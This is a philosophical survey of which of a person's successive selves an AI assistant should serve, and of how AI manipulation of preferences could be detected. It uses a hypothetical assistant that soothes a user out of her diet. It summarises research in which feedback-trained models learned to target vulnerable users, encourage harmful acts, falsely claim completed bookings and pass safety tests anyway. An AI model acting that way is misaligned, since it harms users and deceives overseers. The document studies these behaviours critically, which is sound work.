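History (b) passes the endorsement constraint because the later Alice approves of what the assistant did. Final reward has the same weakness, since in both cases the assistant can get a better evaluation by changing Alice's preferences. The constraint is somewhat safer because the assistant gains nothing from raising her approval above the required level. But if honest encouragement to eat well would leave her with too many regrets, the assistant could still comply by soothing her. It might also change the feedback it uses to estimate her well-being.

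The remaining constraints have to make up for this, but they do so only in some cases. Epistemic integrity rules out soothing her if that leaves her with a false belief about her health, but not if she knows the risk and has stopped caring. Empowerment might slow the assistant down while it is unsure what she wants, but her growing contentment could make it more confident.

The soothing may even increase Alice's inner coherence. At first, her craving for burgers conflicts with her wish to be someone who looks after herself. Kanwal and Tran want the system to resolve such conflicts by bringing practical goals into line with deeper commitments, but the formula only adds up disagreement and doesn't specify which layer should change. An assistant could eliminate the conflict by weakening her commitment, which might be easier than reducing her craving.

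Whether Alice's final approval is good evidence therefore depends mainly on bounded influence. If the limits keep her close to the person she would otherwise have been, her approval is reasonable evidence that the assistant helped her, because the assistant has had little chance to produce that approval. If the limits are loose, her approval is weak evidence. But tight limits would also rule out an excellent tutor, unless the baseline is another excellent tutor.

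Kanwal and Tran mention that a system could require endorsement over a period instead of only at the end. In history (b), a period that began before the soothing took effect would include the time when Alice was horrified by it. But in history (a), such a period would also include the time before she changed her mind about the diet. To treat the two histories differently, the assistant would have to consider what changed her mind, which the endorsement constraint doesn't require.

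## Which of a person's successive selves has authority

Alice's view of the change in her depends on when she is asked. Before the assistant soothed her, she would have objected to losing her concern about her diet, but afterwards she is glad to be rid of it. The tests of authenticity give different results partly because they use her attitudes at different times. Christman's 1991 test depends on whether she would have resisted while the change was happening, so the earlier Alice's attitude decides the result. His 2009 test depends on how she would feel on looking back, and a purely structural account considers only her present attitudes, so both rely on the later Alice. Anyone who prefers one of these tests needs a reason to trust her attitudes at the time it uses more than her attitudes at the other.

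The assistant has to decide whether it must still follow her first instruction, to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. That depends partly on what makes the woman who now wants a burger the same person as the woman who gave the instruction, and on how much it matters that she is.

### The Russian who distrusted his older self

Derek Parfit thought personal identity over time matters less than most people assume. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, compares the survival of a person to that of a nation. Once we know how much of England's people and government carried on after the Norman Conquest, there is nothing further to discover about whether the same nation survived. He thinks the same is true of people. In his view, much of what matters in survival is psychological connectedness, which consists of links such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier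 intention and keeping a character trait. Alice has many more of these links with herself next week than with herself in forty years. Where the links are weak, Parfit finds it natural to speak of earlier and later selves, much as historians divide Russia's history into the Empire and the Soviet Union.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that weaker connections can also weaken moral ties. He imagines a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl, and suggests that the man may not now deserve punishment. Commitments may fade in a similar way. Parfit's example is a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that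 he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he changes his mind, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

Parfit thinks she might reasonably refuse. Normally, the person who received a promise can release the one who made it, whatever the promise says. A general may order his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order, but if he then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. The exception is when something clouds the judgement of the person who received the promise, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes that he made a friend promise to withhold. But the Russian's judgement is clear, so his wife can consider herself still bound only if she believes that she made her promise to the young man she married,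 and that her middle-aged husband is not, in the relevant sense, that man.

Alice's instruction has the same form as the general's first order, so its wording alone cannot stop her from cancelling it. In history (a), where she thought the matter over, she can cancel it just by saying so. If her new request comes at midnight, when she is desperate for a burger, the assistant has some reason to treat her like the smoker, but much less reason to treat her like the Russian. He regarded his ideals as essential to who he was, whereas Alice has the same memories and friends and much the same character with or without her diet, so a change of mind about dinner is little reason to treat her as a new self.

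The example leaves out how the Russian came to lose his ideals, which matters most in history (b). Suppose his wife wanted the estate and spent ten years gently mocking the peasants until he stopped caring about them. She could hardly rely on his release after that, even if he were clearly the same man. Alice's assistant is in a similar position, although it had no such plan. Its job was to help her eat well, and she released it only after it had worn down her reason for asking. This seems the best argument for giving her first instruction more weight in (b) than in (a), and it does not depend on any theory of personal identity.

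### Wants that someone has left behind

From age 7 to 24, Parfit wanted most of all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he would later stop wanting it. He lost the desire without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. If all of a person's desires counted equally, no matter when she had them, he would have had a strong reason to write poems later in life even though he no longer wanted to at all. He thinks most people would find that hard to believe.

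Parfit treats desires separately when they rest on value judgements. If someone stops wanting a thing because she has concluded that it isn't worth wanting, she can ignore the old desire, unless her change of mind was a corruption. Parfit also gives present values priority over predicted ones. In an example he takes from Thomas Nagel, a young man values risk and strong emotions but expects to value security and status in twenty years. If the young man thinks those future values are worthless, he need not give them equal weight. He should defer to them only if he expects to grow wiser, and in that case, Parfit says, he has in effect already changed his mind.

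For an assistant, this counts against serving the person it predicts Alice will become. It also suggests that histories (a) and (b) differ, because Alice rejected the judgement behind her first instruction in (a), when she decided she had been too strict, but may never have rejected it in (b). If someone asked her in (b) whether health matters less than she used to think, she might say no, she just doesn't worry about it any more. Her old wish would then resemble Parfit's wish to be a poet. That is a weak reason for denying her dinner, but the assistant can't claim that she examined her old reasons and found them mistaken.

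### A life story and a single agent

In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Marya Schechtman argues that Parfit overlooks how people connect the parts of their own lives. On her narrative view, people become persons by understanding their experiences as parts of a continuing life story. They needn't think about the story often, but they must be able to explain parts of it when asked, and it must broadly fit the facts. A desire is someone's own to the extent that it makes sense within the story. An earlier request therefore keeps some force if the person's later life makes sense as a continuation of the same story.

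Schechtman later added a condition that she calls empathic access. She imagines a party-loving young woman who becomes a sober matron. The earlier self survives in the matron if she remembers the parties fondly and still finds them somewhat appealing, but much less of that self survives if the memories only mortify her.

This condition is useful in Alice's case, because an assistant could ask whether she still feels why the diet mattered to her. But an assistant that had soothed her for months could also easily suggest a good life story, such as "I used to be an anxious person, and then I learned to relax." The story is less appealing once it includes the reason the assistant was so reassuring. A narrative test must therefore require a full account of how she changed, as Christman's 2009 test does.

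Christine Korsgaard gives Parfit a more practical reply in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989). She argues that a person has to regard herself as one agent, whatever the metaphysics, because she has one body and must decide what to do with it. Most of what people do also takes time. Someone who enrols on a nursing course is counting on her later self to attend the lectures. *Prudence and Perdurance* defends nearly the opposite view, that reasons for action belong to short-lived "agent-stages", stretches of a life just long enough to deliberate and act. On that view, it is hard to see why last month's Alice should have any say over tonight's. Korsgaard could reply that an agent-stage can hardly decide to go on a diet, because it doesn't last long enough to follow one.

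On Korsgaard's view, Alice's first instruction has some force, since an intention that lapses whenever she feels differently is barely an intention. But the earlier Alice doesn't rule the later one. If they are one agent, that agent can reconsider for a good reason, and her new decision is as much her own as her original plan. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard criticises the Russian for treating his older self as an opponent to outmanoeuvre instead of someone he has to share reasons with.

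Her view partly resembles theories of autonomy based on plans, stable cares or character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such theories as linking self-government to the unity of a person's earlier and later selves. These theories suggest that the assistant should ask Alice whether she is revising her plan or just breaking it, since people often know which they are doing.

### Derek, who would hate to be a poet

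Carroll and colleagues turned Parfit's memory of wanting to be a poet into a problem for AI systems. In their example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

An assistant that maximises Derek's initial reward will persuade him to become a poet and then keep encouraging him to remain one, even though he no longer wants to be a poet and scores each step of his new life at −10. An assistant that uses the preferences he would have had without it has the same problem, because without it he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

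Derek's case can arise without deception or pressure, so a test for manipulation may not settle it. Correcting his beliefs may not help much either. If the assistant warns him that he would be unhappy, he can answer that he has already taken that into account.

Parfit's distinction between losing a desire and changing one's mind helps a little. If Derek finds writing poetry miserable but still thinks it is the best thing he could be doing, his ambition still has some authority, and a few encouraging words on a bad morning might be welcome. If he has decided that writing poetry isn't worth it, he made that decision with better information than he had before, and the assistant should stop pushing him.

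### Giving every self a share

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, declines to pick one self. He treats a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves, and proposes that she choose by a weighted average of what they value:

$$U = \sum_i \alpha_i U_i$$

*U*ᵢ is how much self *i* values an outcome, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. She uses her present beliefs for the probabilities of the outcomes. All her selves want true beliefs, so her past and future selves can't complain if she relies on her best current information, but they could complain if she considered only her current values.

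Suppose Derek has to choose between poetry and his office job. His past and present selves value a poet's life at 10 and the job at 2. If he becomes a poet, his future self will value that life at −10. If he keeps the job, his future self will still value it at 2, so the job scores 2 whatever the weights. If he gives his past self a weight of 0.1, his present self 0.4 and his future self 0.5, poetry scores

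$$0.1(10) + 0.4(10) + 0.5(-10) = 0$$

and he should keep the job. If the weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, poetry scores 4 and he should become a poet.

Almost everything therefore depends on how much weight each self gets. Pettigrew thinks the weights may reflect such things as whether one self made sacrifices that benefit another, and how many memories, beliefs and values the selves share. Brandt held that past selves should get no weight, since it would be strange to decide what to do partly by what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, and gives the example of Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician. She gave up time with her friends to practise and to study for a career that could support her music. Two weeks ago her values changed suddenly, and she now wants to study physics. Her earlier work got her the university place. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight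 to the selves who did that work, just as another student might consider the wishes of a grandmother who gave up her own interests to teach her.

That is persuasive as a claim about what Blandine may do, but it is a weaker reason for an assistant to count her old values on her behalf if she would rather forget them.

The averages can also depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. In Pettigrew's example about adopting a child called Sophie, adoption scores 2 when he treats becoming her parent as a single outcome, but 0 when he distinguishes an introverted Sophie from an extroverted one, because his future selves would value the two very differently. Not adopting scores 1 either way, so the recommendation reverses. Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the selves would care about. This is sensible, but it would require Alice's assistant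 to know what matters to versions of Alice who don't exist yet.

Like real-time reward, the weighted average would give Alice's assistant a reason to produce a future Alice who is delighted with burgers. Pettigrew writes about people choosing for themselves, who have less reason to rig the result. A system would need a further rule, perhaps one that gives no weight to selves it produced by manipulation.

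### Values that a person can't yet judge

L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), doubts that Derek could fill in the numbers. Some experiences teach a person things she couldn't have known beforehand and also change what she cares about. Paul's examples include having a child and becoming a vampire. If someone considering becoming a vampire asks friends who have done it, and they are all enthusiastic, she still can't tell whether the life is good or only suits vampires. Paul also argues that relying on other people's reports would mean setting aside her own point of view, which would make her choice less authentic. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover who she would become.

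An AI system may have excellent statistics about what other people report. Suppose Derek's assistant knows that nine out of ten people like him give up poetry within a year. On Pettigrew's approach, Derek can treat this as evidence about his own future values and handle it like any other uncertainty. That seems right if the assistant tells him the figure and leaves the decision to him. Paul's worry is more serious if the assistant acts on the figure without telling him, because Derek's own view of his life then plays no part in the choice.

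Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) concerns people who work towards values that they only partly grasp. A student might take a music appreciation class because she senses that there is more in a symphony than she can hear. She can't yet say what it is, and she knows that her present reasons for going don't fully capture its value. Callard thinks that such a person looks to her later self for the standard, which is the reverse of the Russian's attitude. But not every later self has this authority. The student has to work at learning to hear the music, and she can notice along the way that she is doing it badly.

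If Derek is an aspirant, the assistant could find him an evening class or someone to read his drafts. It should also take it seriously if he turns out to hate writing, since he was trying to find out what a poet's life is worth. Alice in history (b) is not an aspirant, because she never set out to care less about her blood pressure. One weakness of Callard's approach is that people also work hard towards bad values. A new member of Elsa's jazz cult might sincerely try to become like the older members. Her effort would make the change partly her own, but it wouldn't show that the older members are worth imitating.

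### Margo's directive

When someone develops dementia, doctors and families already have to choose between the person's earlier and later selves. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. She read mysteries without keeping her place, painted the same picture over and over, and loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Dworkin asks us to suppose that, while still competent, she signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and that she now has an infection antibiotics would cure.

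Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes one's life good as a whole. Margo's directive expressed her critical interests, and he thinks she can no longer form new views about them, so no later decision of hers can replace it. He concedes that doctors may have other reasons to save a woman who so plainly enjoys her life, but thinks saving her would violate her autonomy.

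Rebecca Dresser replies that many people care less than Dworkin does about the overall shape of their lives. People who sign directives may also know little about living with dementia, and Margo might have written a different directive if she had known how content she would be. This resembles Paul's point about transformative experience, and it weakens the earlier Margo's claim to be the better judge.

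In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska agrees with Dworkin that values deserve more respect than passing enjoyments. But she argues that many patients can still value things after they have lost the ability to plan or to think about their lives as a whole. One of her examples is Dr B, who considered most of the activities at his day centre beneath him but took great pride in helping with a research project. He could not have organised his part in it, but he knew that it mattered to him, and other people could do the planning.

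In 2016, a doctor in the Netherlands ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia who had earlier asked for euthanasia in writing. In her nursing home, she sometimes said that she wanted to die and sometimes that it was not yet time. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and her family held her down when she tried to get up during the procedure. A court acquitted the doctor in 2019. The following year, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that doctors may act on an earlier written request from someone with advanced dementia if they meet the legal conditions. The ruling settled the law but not the dispute between Dworkin and his critics, and the secret sedation gives some reason to sympathize with Dresser.

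None of this supports holding Alice to her first instruction against her considered wishes. Dworkin gives precedence to Margo's earlier decision only because she can no longer make a new one of the same kind. If a Jehovah's Witness had refused a blood transfusion in advance but asked for it while competent, Dworkin would give it to him. Jaworska's argument is more relevant to users who are confused but still care about things. An assistant could help someone like Dr B pursue what he still values without requiring him to show that he can plan for himself. But it would then have a good deal of power to interpret what he values.

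### Could manipulation leave someone else behind?

Parfit mentions the conversion of a pleasure-seeking Italian youth into St Francis as the kind of change that could leave only weak connections between a man and his earlier self. Brainwashing could presumably do this faster. When the dean's brainwashers gave Beth another philosopher's values, she kept her memories and skills but lost the commitments that had shaped her life. If they had also replaced most of her memories, it would be natural to say that Beth was gone and that a new person had taken her place.

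This would be awkward for tests of authenticity. If the woman in the office is new, her love of her work is as much her own as Athena's desires are Athena's, though neither did anything to acquire those attitudes. In that case, the brainwashers did something closer to killing Beth than to corrupting her. A critic can still say that the woman's new values are not her own, but it is hard to say so without also holding that she is still Beth.

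Most people think we can wrong the dead even though they can't complain, so we may also be able to wrong Beth if she is gone. Pettigrew argues that we can at least benefit the dead by bringing about what they consistently valued in life. Parfit considers treating their wishes differently from desires that a living person has abandoned, because death ends a desire without any change of mind. Beth's old desires also ended without her reconsidering how she wanted to live, so they should have at least as much standing as a dead woman's.

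Someone might object that if people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about, the wishes of the dead can't matter either. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper argues that this inference rests on an equivocation. In any case, Beth's complaint would be against the dean, not the new woman.

The assistant changed Alice far less than this. She remembers asking for the diet and is still the same person on any of these views, so any complaint about the soothing is hers to make. The assistant owes her something for what it did even if she never complains, but that does not entitle it to enforce a diet she no longer wants.

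## Whether the conditions can be detected in people and in deployed systems

In history (b), we know that the assistant soothed Alice out of her diet because that is how the example goes. An assistant deciding whether to order a real person's dinner would have only her request, any reasons she gave, and perhaps a record of earlier conversations. To test for endorsement, it would have to rely on her to report which preferences she approves of, and to apply a historical test, it would need her or somebody else to notice how the preference formed. Psychologists have studied how well people do both, and AI researchers have begun to look for signs of manipulation in what assistants write.

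### Defending answers that someone else switched

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues ran the first choice-blindness experiment in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 trials, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants missed 87 per cent of the switches at the time, and that 70 per cent remained undetected after the experiment. Some people justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had, so those features can't have been their reasons for choosing.

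People may not care much which face they picked, so moral opinions are a harder test. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current controversies, such as whether governments may monitor email to fight crime. Participants then read some of their answers aloud and explained them. Before they did so, a lightly glued slip of paper had come off the survey, exposing reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that such surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

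Participants noticed a little under half of the reversals, and 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and agreed that 53 per cent of participants had, at least once, argued clearly for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier. People with the strongest opinions, who had marked 1 or 9, missed fewer reversals but still missed nearly a third. People who described their moral convictions as strong did no better than anyone else.

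Hall and colleagues gave participants several chances afterwards to admit they had noticed the trick, ending with a demonstration of it, and counted anyone who then claimed to have felt that something was wrong. The count therefore probably overstates how many people noticed, even if some were at first too polite to say so.

These results weaken the use of endorsement as a test of whether a person already had a preference. If Alice tells her assistant that she really does want to give up the diet, and explains why, her explanation shows that she can defend the preference, but it is poor evidence that she had it before somebody supplied it. A defender of a structural account can reply that only her present attitudes matter, but must then accept even an attitude that an experimenter produced a minute ago.

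A better reply is that participants endorsed the reversed answers without much thought. Reflective endorsement requires a person to consider the matter, and explaining a survey answer to a stranger in a park takes little consideration. The participants were also mistaken about what they had written, so the truth alone might have restored their original opinions. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that the opinions were never real, because that would imply that about half of Swedes have no real views on the most prominent moral issues in their country. They suggest that some of what they observed may be a healthy openness to change.

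### How long a switched opinion lasts

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether the new opinions last. They secretly altered some of the answers that 140 people had given to a political survey. One group only confirmed the altered answers, while another also gave arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again later in the session and after a week, their opinions had shifted towards the altered answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same pattern.

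This is awkward for any system that tests a preference by asking the person to defend it. Suppose the assistant has put an idea into Alice's head and then asks her why she holds it. Explaining the idea may strengthen it, and she will then endorse it more firmly at the next check. The reflective dialogue that Blair, Larson and Law built could also have this effect, although their study did not test for it. However, a week is short compared with the months in Alice's case, and the participants had nothing at stake in their answers.

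Experiments that tried to influence how people vote have had mixed results. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's survey answers during a Swedish election campaign so that the answers appeared to support the opposing political bloc. Participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the changes, and nearly half then said they might consider voting for the other side.

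Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a similar experiment before a presidential election in Argentina and got a different result. They questioned 56 people face to face, and 3,106 people completed an online version. Online participants let 55 per cent of the altered answers stand, so the basic effect appeared again. But nobody in the face-to-face experiment changed their voting intention. Online, 5 per cent did, compared with 3.9 per cent of a control group whose answers the experimenters had not altered, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

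The Argentine participants were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they did not ask to change them. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. If it is real, an assistant might learn something from a user who endorses a preference but sounds unsure. The evidence for this is weak, though. The online survey moved every altered answer to a point just past the middle of the scale, so people may have been less confident partly because the answer was lukewarm. In an earlier experiment with jam and tea, Hall and colleagues found no loss of confidence when people missed a switch.

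The results may be mixed because votes are harder to move than opinions on single issues. Kanwal and Tran report in a review that choosing something can make people like it more, but mostly when their original preference is weak or uncertain. Strong political loyalties don't always stop people from accepting altered answers as their own, however. Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, altered 136 people's ratings of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump to make them more moderate, and 94 per cent of these people accepted the new ratings as their own and explained them. A shift towards the middle may be easier to accept than a change of side.

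These experiments provide less evidence about historical tests than about endorsement. They do suggest that a person's account of how she came to want something is unreliable, since many participants gave a false account of a decision they had made minutes before. An assistant applying Christman's 2009 test should therefore show Alice the messages rather than ask her to recall how her concern about her diet faded.

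### Onlookers who judge by their own values

An onlooker might be better than the person herself at detecting whether the conditions are met. Christman's tests often require an onlooker, because somebody has to work out how the person would react to her own history. But the onlooker's moral views may influence their judgment.

In *Value Judgments and the True Self*, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe (2014) gave people short descriptions of strangers and asked what reflected each stranger's "true self", or who that person was deep down. Participants were more likely to see the true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. Another study in the paper used changes that liberals and conservatives evaluate differently, and participants' answers followed their own moral values.

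They also tested whether people identify the true self with feelings or with considered beliefs. One version of a story described a man who believed that homosexuality was wrong but felt attracted to other men. Another described a man who believed that homosexuality was acceptable but had negative feelings about it. Readers tended to identify the man's true self with whichever they approved of, the belief or the feeling. Later work led by Julian De Freitas found the same tendency to see the true self as good in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and among people with a low opinion of humanity.

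Participants in the studies read brief stories about strangers and answered questions about a true self, not about which preferences anyone should satisfy. Somebody who knows Alice well might be less biased. But the result is a serious problem for tests that depend on an onlooker, and it gives some support to the argument that people who apply a test of authenticity will tend to disqualify the preferences they dislike. This can happen even when the onlooker is honest and has nothing to gain. For example, a doctor who disapproves of fast food may sincerely see the dieting Alice as the real one.

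The same bias may affect how philosophers react to their examples. Most readers probably think the unwilling addict's wish to refrain is more truly his own than his craving. Frankfurt would say this is because the man wants to act on that wish, but it may also be because readers think people shouldn't take drugs. We can separate these explanations by imagining a gang member who feels sorry for his victims and wishes he didn't. His second-order volition is to be ruthless, so on Frankfurt's account his pity is the alien desire. But many people would say the pity shows who he really is.

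A similar reversal could help check an onlooker's verdict. Suppose someone judges that Alice's request is not her own because an assistant gradually soothed her worries. We could ask the same person about a woman with an eating disorder whose assistant soothed her worries about food in the same way, without telling her, until she ate normally. If the onlooker objects only in Alice's case, the objection is probably to what Alice now wants rather than to how she came to want it. A substantive account allows the content of a preference to matter, so it can accept this objection, but a historical account can't.

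### Models that learn whom to manipulate

An assistant's words are easier to study than a person's history, because the developers have a record of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether an assistant would learn to manipulate people if developers trained it on users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose makers had already trained it to behave safely. They then repeated the following steps:

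1. The model talks to simulated users, whose messages other language models write.
2. The simulated users give each conversation something like a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
3. Further training makes the model more likely to produce replies like the ones that earned a thumbs up.

The experiments used four settings. In one that resembled therapy, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, highly rated replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. In the second, users asked for a booking and could not see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In the third, it learned to nudge people who were unsure about a harmful action into trying it, and in the fourth, to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme.

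Not every user will reward a chatbot therapist for approving of a relapse, so Williams and colleagues also mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. A language model wrote background details suggesting that some users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and that the rest made their own decisions. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

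This makes auditing difficult. Suppose an auditor reads 100 conversations at random and 2 per cent of users are vulnerable. The probability that none of the 100 involves a vulnerable user is

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

so about one audit in eight would find nothing wrong. The average audit would find two bad conversations in a hundred, which could look like occasional mistakes. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original one. Adding ordinary safety training improved the scores on such tests without removing much of the manipulation. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes left the model with subtler forms of manipulation.

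The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in products. The users were simulated, and their background details may have made the vulnerable ones easier to identify than vulnerable people usually are. Williams and colleagues concede that the setting where the model nudges users towards harmful actions is unrealistic, because users who follow the advice have a good experience and rate the model more highly.

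The experiment also measured manipulative behaviour, not lasting changes in what people want. The users in the therapy setting already wanted to do harmful things, and the model did not try to give them new desires. Each of those conversations was a single reply, so the model had no time to change anyone gradually, as Alice's assistant did. That makes the result more worrying in one respect, because it suggests that shortening a system's planning horizon would not have prevented the manipulation.

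### One and a half million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar problems among real users, in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The study comes closest to testing for authenticity in a deployed system. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentic to her own values, or her actions conflict with those values.

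A single conversation seldom reveals someone's deeper values, so the study mainly measured the potential for each problem. For value judgements, this meant looking for users who let the assistant make moral judgements for them. In typical cases, a user repeatedly asked whether she was in the wrong, and the assistant called her partner toxic or told her to leave him. This is a loose measure of inauthenticity, because someone who asks whether she was rude to her sister and accepts the answer may share every value behind it.

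They also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user acting on a delusion or regretting a message the assistant had written. The main results were:

| Problem | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | User ratings where it happened |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% | Above average |
| Inauthentic value judgements | 0.01–0.1% | None detected | Below average |
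| Actions at odds with one's values | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% | Below average |

(The percentages are shares of all conversations. The ratings come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate.)

The rates were much higher for some topics. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the problems, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Among conversations that users rated, such problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in an assistant.

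Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems. This suggests that training directly on users' ratings would be risky, because it could create the kind of incentive that Williams and colleagues simulated. But people may have liked those conversations for other reasons, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested the kind of scoring model that companies use to train assistants, using 360 artificial prompts chosen to elicit these problems. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

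The reliability of the percentages depends on the classifier, which was another version of Claude. To check it, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, each with four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). The classifier matched the person's rating 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. The 96 per cent figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except severe.

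When a problem is this rare, even a low false-positive rate can greatly inflate the count. A quick screening step passed 110,233 conversations to the main classifier, which found severe distortion in about 1,140, or 0.076 per cent of the full sample. If the classifier wrongly found severe distortion in 1 per cent of the conversations it examined, about 1,100 of those 1,140 would be errors. Checking 50 conversations can't rule out that error rate. The count could also be too low, because the screening step discarded roughly 12 per cent of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not precise estimates.

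Sharma and colleagues detected no inauthentic value judgements that had actually occurred, but this result needs even more caution. They had no confirmed examples to test the classifier on, so the below-average ratings for that category should also carry little weight. They also relied on users to express regret, often in phrases like "it wasn't me", so in effect they were testing whether people disown what they did. Someone whose values had changed completely would have nothing to disown, which is probably why they insist that finding no cases doesn't mean there were none. Most users who acted on distorted beliefs went on believing them.

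This method would almost certainly miss history (b). Alice expresses no regret, and each of the assistant's replies looks sensible by itself. The classifier also examines one conversation at a time, but the soothing is visible only across months of conversations. The method would be better at detecting someone who sends her boyfriend a message the assistant wrote and regrets it an hour later.

### A user who likes palindromes

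Another approach is to give every assistant the same test. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,000 messages from simulated users to measure six behaviours, including avoiding value manipulation, that they think support people's control over their own lives. They tested 25 language models and used other models to score the replies.

In that test, the user states an odd value and must choose between it and something more conventional, such as money. For example, a woman who cares deeply about palindromes might ask for help choosing between a flat at number 1221 and a cheaper one at number 1222. A model does well if it accepts her value and helps her act on it, and badly if it steers her towards saving money. Sturgeon and colleagues chose harmless, arbitrary values so that a model's safety rules would not affect the result. Anthropic's models supported users'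 agency best overall but did worst on this test.

The low score doesn't show that those models manipulate people, by most of the definitions philosophers have proposed. Telling the woman openly how much the palindrome will cost her each year is ordinary rational persuasion, even if it goes on a little too long. The test comes closer to measuring whether an assistant respects values it finds strange. That is worth measuring, particularly because human onlookers tend to find their own values in other people's true selves.

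A model can also pass this test and still behave like Alice's assistant. The user states her value in a single message, so the test doesn't show whether the model would weaken that value over many conversations. By the time Alice asks for a burger, an assistant that simply respects what she says she values would order it. Sturgeon and colleagues describe their benchmark as a diagnostic tool and discourage treating it as a score to maximise. They also compared the automated scores for a subset of the replies with scores from 468 people. That comparison can show whether people agree about which replies support a user's agency, but not whether the replies change anyone.

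### From one conversation to a changed value

Researchers have more direct evidence that AI systems can change what people believe. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had a chatbot argue with Americans about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) gave people a writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate about social media. Its suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

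Neither experiment is quite about values. Conspiracy theories make factual claims, and the survey about social media came immediately after the writing task. Sharma and colleagues also cite two randomised trials from 2025 on the psychological effects of sustained AI use, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to well-being. But well-being is a different outcome too, and the later Alice might report feeling better than ever.

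No researchers in these studies measured people's values before an AI system influenced them, measured them again months later, and then asked whether they still accepted the change after learning how it came about. Researchers could do this with a harmless preference, such as a taste for jazz. They could randomly assign people to an assistant that quietly encourages that taste or to one that doesn't, compare the groups after six months, and then show each person the record. They would also need to ask everyone at the start whether they would object to such influence. People's reactions to the record would then show how often Christman's 2009 test and his 1991 test disagree in practice.

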